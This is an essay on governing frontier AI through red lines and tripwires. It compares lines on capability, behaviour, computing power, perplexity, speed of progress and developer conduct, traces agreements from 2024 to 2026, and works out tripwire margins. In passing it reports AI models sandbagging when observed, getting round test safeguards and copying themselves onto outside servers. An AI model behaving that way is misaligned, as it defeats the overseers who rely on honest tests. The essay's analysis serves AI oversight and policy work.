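# Red lines and tripwires for halting frontier AI development when a developer's intentions are uncertain

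## What red lines and tripwires are, and who would act on them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the projects that build them. A red line is a limit on what such a model may do, or on what people may do with it. Whoever draws the line declares that crossing it is unacceptable and threatens a halt or another forceful response. It may be too late to start preparing once the line is crossed, so a line also needs a tripwire, which is a measurable sign, at the line or before it, that triggers a response the parties have already agreed on.

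The idea gained ground among AI scientists in 2024 and reached heads of government in 2026. It is hard to apply because the person who has to decide seldom sees a red line being crossed. They usually have to rely on test scores, documents and other people's accounts, and may not know whether the developer intended the crossing.

The examples in the table come from one invented case, in which a government has forbidden AI systems to copy themselves onto outside computers without human approval, and a company is training a model that may be able to do so.

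| Term | Meaning | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Red line | A limit whose crossing someone has declared unacceptable, on pain of a halt or another forceful response | No AI system may copy itself onto outside computers without human approval. |
| Tripwire | A measurable sign, at or before a red line, that triggers a response agreed beforehand | Once the model completes 5 of the 10 steps of copying itself in a test, outside inspectors arrive within a week. |
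| If-then commitment | A promise that if a model shows capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work waits until they are | If the model completes 8 of the 10 steps, the company will train it only on machines with no internet connection, and will stop work until it has such machines. |
| Halt | Stopping a training run, a deployment or a line of research, for a fixed time or until a condition holds | The company stops the training run for 30 days. |
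| Intervention | Any act that changes what a developer does, from a demand for records to the destruction of equipment | The regulator makes the company hand over its test logs. |
| False positive (false alarm) | Acting against a developer that has not crossed the line | The regulator shuts the run down, then learns that the model had found the test's answers online and cannot copy itself at all. |
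| False negative (missed warning) | Failing to act against a developer that has crossed the line | The regulator accepts a clean test report while a copy of the model is already running on a rented server. |

Both kinds of error depend on where the line is drawn. If a regulator stops a careless company just short of the line, that counts as a false alarm, even if most people would welcome the decision.

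*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, separates lines on uses from lines on behaviours. A line on use, such as a ban on mass surveillance with AI, restricts what people do with a system, even if the system is capable of more. A line on behaviour requires the system to be designed so that it does not cross the line even when a user orders it to. The essay likens such lines to the safeguards against nuclear meltdowns and mechanical failures in aircraft. The distinction bears on intent because a model can break a rule on behaviour without anyone at the company wanting it to, whereas someone who breaks a rule on use has generally chosen to.

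Published proposals offer less on tripwires. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025) reports on a closed-door session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. One recommendation from the session was for "capability-based stop-gaps", which are triggers at particular milestones that would automatically tighten restrictions before a wider loss of control and could mark the moment to slow or stop development. These would work as tripwires, but their thresholds are "yet to be defined". Participants said the thresholds are hard to define because AI systems already help to train other AI systems, the process is continuous, and any cut-off along it will look arbitrary to somebody.

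### Three possible actors

A developer can halt its own work. It has better evidence than anyone else because it holds the model, the training records and the internal messages, and can quickly rerun a doubtful test. It also knows more than any outsider about its own purposes, although teams in a large company may hide things from one another. It can halt without a law or proof to a court, and can resume the next day. However, the people who weigh the evidence also stand to lose from a delay, and their competitors may carry on.

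How much a government can learn about a developer in its own jurisdiction depends on what the law lets it demand and what employees choose to report. The experts in London wanted companies to disclose large AI workloads and computing providers to keep logs of them, so that regulators could see when and where someone trains a highly capable system. They also proposed that regulators begin by measuring whether companies follow their published safety policies. A government can request records, impose fines or order a project shut down, but only as far as statutes permit and judges will uphold. Whether it uses these powers also depends on political will. The same experts expected governments and companies to cite national security, particularly the race with China, as grounds for accepting only superficial oversight.

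A state that suspects a project abroad is in a much worse position. It has no right to inspect anything. It relies on satellite pictures, chip purchases, intercepted messages, defectors and whatever the project publishes, and it cannot test the model unless it has stolen it. Its options range from protest and negotiation to export controls, sanctions, sabotage and military attack. No court stands above the two parties, and the target can retaliate. Even the milder measures can provoke retaliation. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Within days China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures, according to the same newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump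 as China's best option to contain chip row*. Washington's declared concern was its technological lead, and nobody presented the controls as a response to a crossed red line, but they are the sort of tool a state would use to respond to one.

The developer has the most evidence, the government has less, and a foreign state has the least, yet the most extreme measure available to each gets harsher in the same order. A standard of proof that suits a company pausing its own training run would be reckless for a state considering sabotage.

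### From a measurement to expected harm

Any of these actors has to make three inferences before it can choose a response.

Whoever applies a red line or tripwire starts with a measurement, such as a test score, and has to judge whether it reveals a dangerous capability or a dangerous act. The score may be too high because the model saw the answers beforehand, or too low because the model performed below its ability. The London experts listed "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being observed, among the behaviours already seen in advanced systems.

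If the capability is real, the next step is to infer the developer's intent from its actions. Intent here covers what a developer aims at, what it knows and what risks it knowingly takes. The company may have built the capability on purpose, may have noticed it and continued anyway, or may not know that it exists.

The last inference combines capability and intent into expected harm, the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability. An example with invented numbers shows how much intent can matter. A regulator thinks it 60% likely that a model can copy itself onto outside computers. If it can, the regulator sees a 30% chance that the company knows and intends to carry on, and a 70% chance that the company is unaware and would fix the problem once told. A serious incident would cost $10 billion. The regulator puts the probability of an incident over the coming year at 20% if the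 company knows and carries on and 2% if it was unaware, and assumes no risk if the model cannot copy itself.

- If the regulator were sure that the company was unaware, the expected harm would be 0.6 × 0.02 × $10 billion, or $120 million.
- If it were sure that the company meant to carry on, the figure would be 0.6 × 0.20 × $10 billion, or $1.2 billion.
- On its actual beliefs the figure is 0.7 × $120 million + 0.3 × $1.2 billion, or $444 million.

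The test score is the same in every case, and so is the red line, which is defined without reference to intent. The expected harm differs tenfold because intent helps predict what the developer will do next.

Which response will work also depends on the developer's intent. A telephone call may be enough for a company that did not know about the problem. If the company did know, a call would give it time to move the model or tamper with the logs, so a surprise inspection would work better. Intent matters little in some cases, such as when a model is already spreading across outside servers and someone has to stop it before working out who is to blame.

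Some proposals try to spare the regulator part of this work by shifting the burden of proof to developers. Under the proposal in the OECD-hosted essay, once experts and policymakers have defined a line well enough, developers must show in advance that their systems will stay within it. A regulator could then refuse permission without evidence that a system had crossed the line. But the essay concedes that developers of today's large language models "probably" cannot give such a proof. Applied strictly, the rule would stop every frontier developer at once, careful or not. Its supporters may accept that result, but it is a far larger step than halting one project on suspicion.

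### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

Companies wrote the first limits of this kind for themselves. In late 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, both of which tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. Scientists soon asked for lines that would bind everyone. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. It has five headings: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. The line on deception forbids systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other lines, which protects the evidence needed to judge those lines.

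The statement also has a plan for enforcement. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Developers would bear the burden of proof here too.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to identify risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, and 20 technology organisations signed voluntary safety commitments, according to the OECD-hosted essay. The governments' agreement is an if-then commitment, which is weaker than a prohibition because it allows systems to cross a threshold if there is effective mitigation. Each company also continued to choose its own thresholds.

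The Global Call for AI Red Lines was an attempt to close that gap. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) initiated it with partners including The Future Society, and they launched it on 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and ministers, Nobel and Turing Prize winners and AI pioneers, along with more than 50 organisations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a few paragraphs long. It warns of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation and the loss of meaningful human control, and leaves the red lines to be negotiated. It calls on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with the agreement already operational and robustly enforced by then.

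### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No such agreement had been reached by the end of November 2026, and with a month left the target looked unachievable. Governments had instead issued a series of declarations, none of which requires anyone to stop building AI systems.

Support for the idea was weak in early 2026. In February, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain signed a non-binding set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China signed, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The next month, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress on AI governance might become politically possible only after a crisis.

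Something like a mild version of that followed on 21 September, when 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, endorsed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round test safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to explore setting up an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. This would be an international tripwire, with a meeting as the agreed response. But Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and that neither the United States nor China had signed it at its launch.

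On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The companies also promised outside testing and mechanisms for shutting their models down, but, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A shutdown mechanism makes a halt possible but doesn't determine when anyone must use it. CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, which seems fair on this point.

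The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, separately set up a dialogue in late September on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel doesn't commit either side to a halt, but a state that suspects a foreign project could use it to ask before acting.

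In Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later Bessent announced that the two men had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is the closest thing to a red line that the two countries agreed on in 2026, but it concerns military use and does not cover the development of frontier models. The public account of the agreement comes largely from Bessent, and Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

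At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On his one-year schedule, the framework would arrive in late 2027, almost a year after the Global Call's deadline, and his request does not guarantee that it would contain a red line.

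## Choosing what the line forbids

Existing proposals base red lines on six things: what a model can do, what it actually does, its estimated risk, how much computing power went into it, how fast AI is improving, and how the developer treats the people who check on it. The choice largely determines who can tell whether a developer has crossed the line. It also determines how a developer would try to continue development while obeying the wording.

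### Capability

Most published lines concern capability, and one of the fuller accounts of how to pick them is now two years old. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities for use in if-then commitments. He calls them tripwires, but a government could also forbid them outright. AI companies had already published similar lists without explaining how they arrived at them. Karnofsky stated five criteria:

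- There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability, widely released without special safeguards, would add to the risks that society already faces.
- The safeguards are hard to build. If a quick fix exists, developers should simply apply it.
- Without the safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
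- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

The two damage tests can imply the same expected loss. If "nontrivial" means a 2% chance and "substantial" means 20% (invented figures), the expected loss is $2 billion in both cases. Karnofsky also accounts for how society would defend itself. A model that is good at fraud might cause heavy losses at first, but banks would then spend more on detection, and total losses might never approach his thresholds.

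His six capabilities are advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon, helping modest state programmes build far worse ones, making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, raising a modest state's hackers to the level of the top intelligence services, greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software vulnerabilities, and automating AI research itself. He admits that some meet his damage test better than others. Pandemics can cost trillions of dollars, while the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion, and he thinks the case for the two cyber capabilities is probably weaker than for some of the others.

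His wording on AI research is a good example of a capability line. It applies once AI can do the work of a leading company's main research teams, or an equivalent amount of work, at a similar cost. A developer crosses the line when such a model exists, even if nobody has yet used it that way. Only the developer and those it gives access to the model can find out whether the line has been crossed. A developer that prefers not to know can test the model with too little time or poor tools and truthfully report that the model failed.

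OpenAI attached a stricter response to a similar capability. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement when it can fully automate AI research. The sign can be either a research agent of superhuman ability or several months in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. This is a red line in the full sense, but OpenAI set it and also judges whether its own models have crossed it.

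The broadest capability line is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Nobody can test for superintelligence until it has been built, so a regulator would have to enforce the ban through a lower line on something measurable. The word "essentially" would also lead to legal disputes.

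On 30 November 2026, OpenAI suggested a softer version, with "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Both proposals require somebody to declare that conditions are good enough, but neither names a body to do it.

### Behaviour

The words "be able to" can determine whether a red line forbids a capability or a behaviour. The Beijing statement of 2024 says that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes it in a shorter form that omits those words: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Under the original wording, a model crosses the line if it shows in a laboratory that it could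 copy itself, whereas under the shorter wording it must actually do so.

The shorter version has one advantage, which is that outsiders may detect a violation without any access to the developer. A model that copies itself onto someone else's computer leaves traces there, and the computer's owner or a cloud provider may notice them. However, they notice only after the model has copied itself, when stopping the copy may be difficult. A line on capability gives earlier warning, but it also applies to models that would never have misbehaved.

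Self-improvement is harder to see from outside than self-copying because it happens on the developer's own machines. The Beijing statement closes one obvious loophole by also covering the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, but the word "approval" leaves a larger one. An engineer who clicks once to approve a month of work by a thousand AI agents has given explicit human approval, and if she also supplies the computers, she has arguably given assistance. The company would then be obeying the rule even though its models did nearly all the work on their successor.

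### Estimated risk

Neither kind of line distinguishes a dangerous model on a sealed machine from the same model on the open internet. A line on estimated risk does, because the estimate takes safeguards into account, and it comes closest to what people care about. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports one example, a law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let regulators block training, releases or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk.

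Somebody then has to decide how much risk is unacceptable and estimate how much a given model poses. Suppose a law forbids any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe (all these numbers are invented). The company estimates a 10% chance that a criminal group tries to misuse its model, a 10% chance that the group then gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that it then succeeds. The product is 0.001, so the model just passes. An inspector who puts each probability at 20% gets 0.008, eight times the limit. Neither can easily prove the other wrong, since the catastrophe has not happened. A developer can therefore meet the limit by making optimistic assumptions, even if anyone with the figures can check the multiplication.

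Karnofsky avoids part of this difficulty by using estimates of damage to decide where the lines should go, but defining the lines by capabilities. Experts can dispute the estimate in public beforehand, and nobody has to reopen it during a training run. This seems a better use of risk estimates than putting them in the rule.

### Computing power

Computing power is much easier to measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. Developers that cross this threshold take on extra duties but don't have to stop. A prohibition could use the same wording with a higher number. The developer can count the operations, its cloud provider can check the count against its own logs, and a foreign state can roughly estimate it from the data centre's size and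 electricity use.

The weakness is that computing power is only an input. If the computation needed to train an equally good model falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years (again with invented numbers). A developer could then build the model that the limit was meant to prevent with about a tenth of its allowance. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made this objection in a personal capacity, saying that a very large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Amodei also prefers thresholds on capability to caps on computing power, though Diario TI notes that his essay proposes no values for those thresholds.

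### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that would capture gains in efficiency as well as size. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by what actually comes next. The formula, as given in *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index*, amounts to this:

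perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens )

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. The average, 1.386, is the log-perplexity. Its exponential, the perplexity, is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if there were four equally likely options. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.924 and a perplexity of about 2.5.

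OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, measured on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table converts OpenAI's figures into perplexity, assuming the usual natural logarithms. The capabilities come from Pachocki's account, reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

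| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Capability that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A later OpenAI model | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Models to come | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone, in his example reported by Free Press Journal, would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written chain of thought. OpenAI added a week later that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can monitor the model, since models have become harder to monitor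 as they have grown more capable. Amodei had earlier suggested similar checkpoints, at which a developer would have to produce evidence of specific safety properties before continuing, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. But Pachocki set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, so the line forbids nothing until someone supplies a number.

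A rule based on perplexity is attractive because a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop before going too far, whereas it often discovers a new capability only after building the model. A single number is also hard to dispute. Pachocki admits four limitations, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out, and developers could use at least two of them to get around the rule.

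Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies train and test on different data and cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If the first cuts the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.80. If the second cuts it into 80 longer tokens, its score is 1.00 and it looks much weaker. A developer close to the limit could exploit this. *the weighted perplexity benchmark tokenizer normalized* describes a correction, which assumes that a text holds the same amount of information however it is divided. Microsoft has shown that comparison is possible in favourable conditions. It measured its MAI-2 Base model at 0.819 on OpenAI's own test set, with the same tokenizer, and put it in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thezvi, Microsoft described its access to the test set as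 a special case and suggested that companies might have to report bits per byte instead, which does not depend on how they cut up the text.

The most serious of the four problems is that perplexity doesn't reflect any of the capability gained after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity at all. thezvi points out that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

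Pachocki admits two other limitations, both about what a score means. First, perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it was not obvious in advance which capabilities would appear at which level. Second, no one knows the lowest achievable score. As models approach it, progress on the measure will appear to slow while each small improvement makes a larger difference to what models can do, so limits set at equal intervals would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

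*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) found by analysis that lower perplexity does not guarantee a more accurate model. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 three times in a row, and it is the model's top choice each time. The model is always right, and its perplexity is 2.5. A second model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and prefers a wrong answer on the last. It is right only two times out of three, yet its perplexity is 1.6. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and on this evidence using it alone would be unwise.

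### Speed of progress

A line can also limit how fast AI improves. Karnofsky gave his AI research capability a second definition of this type, covering AI that "by any mechanism" leads to a dramatic acceleration compared with the pace of 2022 to 2024. Under this wording, a regulator would not have to prove what caused the acceleration. This matters now because OpenAI's perplexity curve steepened sharply in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. A rule against only AI-caused acceleration would lead to a long argument over how much automation contributed, while a rule against any acceleration might stop a company whose human researchers were responsible for the progress.

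Outsiders can follow the pace of public releases, but a company that holds back its best models can look slower than it is. It could also save up several improvements and present them as one. Insiders have better information, and some have begun to report it. Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

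A waiting period controls speed without requiring anyone to measure it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation. Amodei's target is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human involvement, which he distinguishes from using AI as an aid. Diario TI reports that his proposed law would bar a developer from using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

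The comparison is apt, since a fixed wait has more effect the faster the process runs. If building a model takes six months, 14 days adds about 8%. If AI cuts the building time to four weeks, the same 14 days adds 50%, and a 90-day wait more than quadruples the cycle. (The building times are invented, and the calculation overstates the delay because the previous model can carry on working during the wait.)

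Olle Häggström, a mathematician and a critic of the AI companies, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models between the take-off of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of 90 days would add up to about a year and a half, long enough for a legislature to act if it can agree in that time. Constantin reports that Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Häggström's objection therefore applies more to the wait's current length than to the mechanism.

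To check compliance, an inspector would need the company's computing logs and some understanding of what each job was for. The wording leaves several loopholes. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and a company that released many small improvements could claim that none of them did. The restricted period starts after training, so unfinished versions of the model might do the forbidden research before then. The proposed law's exemption for safety work is sensible, but researchers often use the same experiments to make a model safer and more capable, and a company could easily relabel a project.

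### The developer's conduct

A line on the developer's conduct requires only that somebody ask a question and note the response, whereas all the lines so far require somebody to understand the model or the research. The EU's AI Act again provides a wording, allowing the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose model for failing to hand over requested documents, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or denying access to the model for an evaluation.

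If a red line forbids refusing inspections, an inspector who is turned away knows at once that the company has crossed it. Even a foreign government can tell when a project refuses a visit, provided the visit was agreed beforehand. Concealment is harder to detect because the evidence has to come from another source, such as an employee or a second set of records. A company can also comply without giving inspectors useful information, by delivering a million pages of logs or by letting them test one model while the relevant work happens on another.

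Innocent developers also keep secrets, and this is the greater difficulty. After OpenAI published its perplexity scores, people called on Anthropic to do the same. thezvi joined them, but pointed out that Anthropic had just listed on the stock market and that securities law might temporarily prevent it from publishing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that by 5 December Anthropic had released figures, along with a list of the disadvantages of using such scores to pace development. Treating its silence as concealment would have been too hasty. A workable rule on conduct must therefore list what the developer has to show, to whom and by when, and provide a confidential way to show it, so that few innocent explanations remain for a refusal.

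### What researchers think of red lines

People who build these systems disagree about whether red lines are a good idea. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through published papers on self-improvement and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional connections and earlier participants' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits.

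Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group split over whether regulators should set red lines. Almost all favoured measures based on transparency. The sample is small, and only 14% of those invited agreed to an interview, so these proportions are weak evidence about researchers in general.

Part of the explanation may be that such a line is hard to specify. The study's interviewers described AI systems for automating research as ones "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". They took the term from an earlier definition, which requires systems that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. A coding assistant that saves an engineer an hour a day might satisfy the first definition but falls far short of the second. Most participants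 also expected gradual progress from tools that speed up researchers to systems that handle parts of a project alone, and then to systems that run the whole cycle. The experts in London had the same difficulty with their thresholds.

Transparency avoids the problem because a company can report what its models do without anyone deciding what is too much. It also addresses a concern about secrecy. Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view, and one called this a big risk factor "because there's just less information". Every kind of line discussed above depends on information that the developer holds, so a government that wants red lines needs transparency anyway. But with transparency alone, a regulator could receive an accurate report every week as a company automated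 its entire research department, and still have no agreed point at which to object.

### The case for crude rules

Supporters of red lines can accept most of these complaints about wording and still want the lines. A company that considers slowing down needs to know that its competitors will do the same, and OpenAI complains that it now makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A rule based on fine judgement does little to help, because if company A believes its model is safe on the basis of a 200-page risk assessment, company B has to trust the people who wrote it. A number that both companies can measure, or a fixed wait that inspectors can verify in the logs, requires much less trust. Crude rules also make it harder for a nervous regulator to justify not acting.

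Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in a comment quoted by thezvi. Karnofsky argues that companies should not wait for a full cost-benefit analysis before committing to safeguards, because they are not waiting for one before building larger systems.

The reply is persuasive for agreements among companies, where a badly placed line usually causes a few weeks' delay. It is weaker for a state considering sabotage or an attack. A crude line makes it easier to agree that a crossing has occurred, but the crossing is then weaker evidence of danger. A developer that exceeds a limit on computing power by 5% has crossed the line but may have built nothing harmful. The more forceful the response, the more closely the line needs to track the harm itself. Unfortunately, this favours lines on capability and risk, which are the hardest for outsiders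 to check.

### Rewriting a vague line

Seven questions expose most of the weaknesses in a draft. Here they are applied to the self-improvement half of the Beijing line, whose signatories were writing a declaration of principle and could not fairly be expected to address them all.

| Question | Answer under the Beijing wording |
|---|---|
| Which systems does it cover? | All of them, even a spam filter that retrains itself every night |
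| What does it forbid? | Being able to "improve itself", which might mean correcting a typing error in its own code or designing its successor |
| What makes the act permissible? | Human approval and assistance, with no limit on how much one person may approve at once |
| Who checks, and what may they see? | The line names nobody, though the statement proposes registration and audits |
| What is the cheapest way to comply without changing anything? | A standing approval for whatever the model does |
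| What if the evidence is missing? | No answer |
| What happens after a crossing? | No specific response |

A regulator could rewrite the line as follows. All the numbers are invented.

> No developer may let a covered model choose training data, write training code or run experiments for another model unless a named employee has approved that piece of work in writing before it starts. A covered model is any model that can complete at least 20 of the regulator's 40 AI research tasks, together with its unfinished versions and any model trained on its outputs. Each piece of work may last at most three days, and no employee may approve more than ten a day. The developer must keep all approvals and computing logs for two years and show them to the regulator's inspectors within 48 hours of a request. A developer that is missing logs or refuses a request has also crossed the line. After crossing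 the line, a developer must stop all research by covered models on other models until the inspectors have accounted for the work.

The new version is longer and clumsier, and it combines a line on capability with lines on behaviour and conduct. It still has a loophole, since an employee can sign ten approvals a day without reading them, but an inspector can pick an approval at random and ask the employee to explain it.

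## Setting the tripwire ahead of the line

A regulator that tests only for the red line will usually find out about a crossing after it has happened. Tests take place every few months, and a model can cross the line the day after one. Once a test detects the crossing, inspectors, lawyers and engineers need time to act, and the developer's models may keep improving in the meantime. The test may also underestimate a model's ability. The tripwire has to sit far enough below the line to allow for these delays and underestimates.

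### Calculating the margin

If capability doubles at a steady rate, one formula gives the margin:

margin = 2^((test interval + response time) / doubling time) × understatement factor

The tripwire is the line divided by the margin. The test interval plus the response time is the longest period that can pass between a clean test and an effective response. Dividing that period by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that fit into it. The understatement factor is the model's real capability divided by its test score.

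METR's time horizon is a convenient unit of capability. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a red line forbids any model with a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. The regulator tests every 3 months and needs 2 months to respond, the horizon doubles every 4 months, and models can do tasks twice as long as their scores suggest. In those 5 months combined, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.38. Multiplying by 2 to account for the understated scores gives a margin of about 4.8, which puts the tripwire near 8.4 hours.

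The margin is just wide enough in the worst case, when a model scores slightly below the tripwire on a test.

| Month | Test score | Real horizon | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 8.4 hours | 16.8 hours | The model passes |
| 3 | 14.1 hours | 28.3 hours | The next test sets off the tripwire |
| 5 | 20 hours | 40 hours | The response takes effect as the model reaches the line |

The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for models since 2024. At that pace, the time horizon doubles 1.7 times in five months, so the margin grows to a factor of about 6.5 and the tripwire drops to 6.1 hours. Testing more often, at monthly intervals, would let the regulator raise the tripwire in the original example from 8.4 to 11.9 hours.

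The three actors who might use a tripwire need very different margins. The figures below are again invented, with a four-month doubling time throughout.

| Who acts | Time between readings | Time to respond | Understatement factor | Margin | Tripwire for a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 1 month | 2 weeks | 2 | 2.6 | 15.4 hours |
| Its government | 3 months | 6 months | 2 | 9.5 | 4.2 hours |
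| A rival state | 6 months | 12 months | 4 | 91 | 27 minutes |

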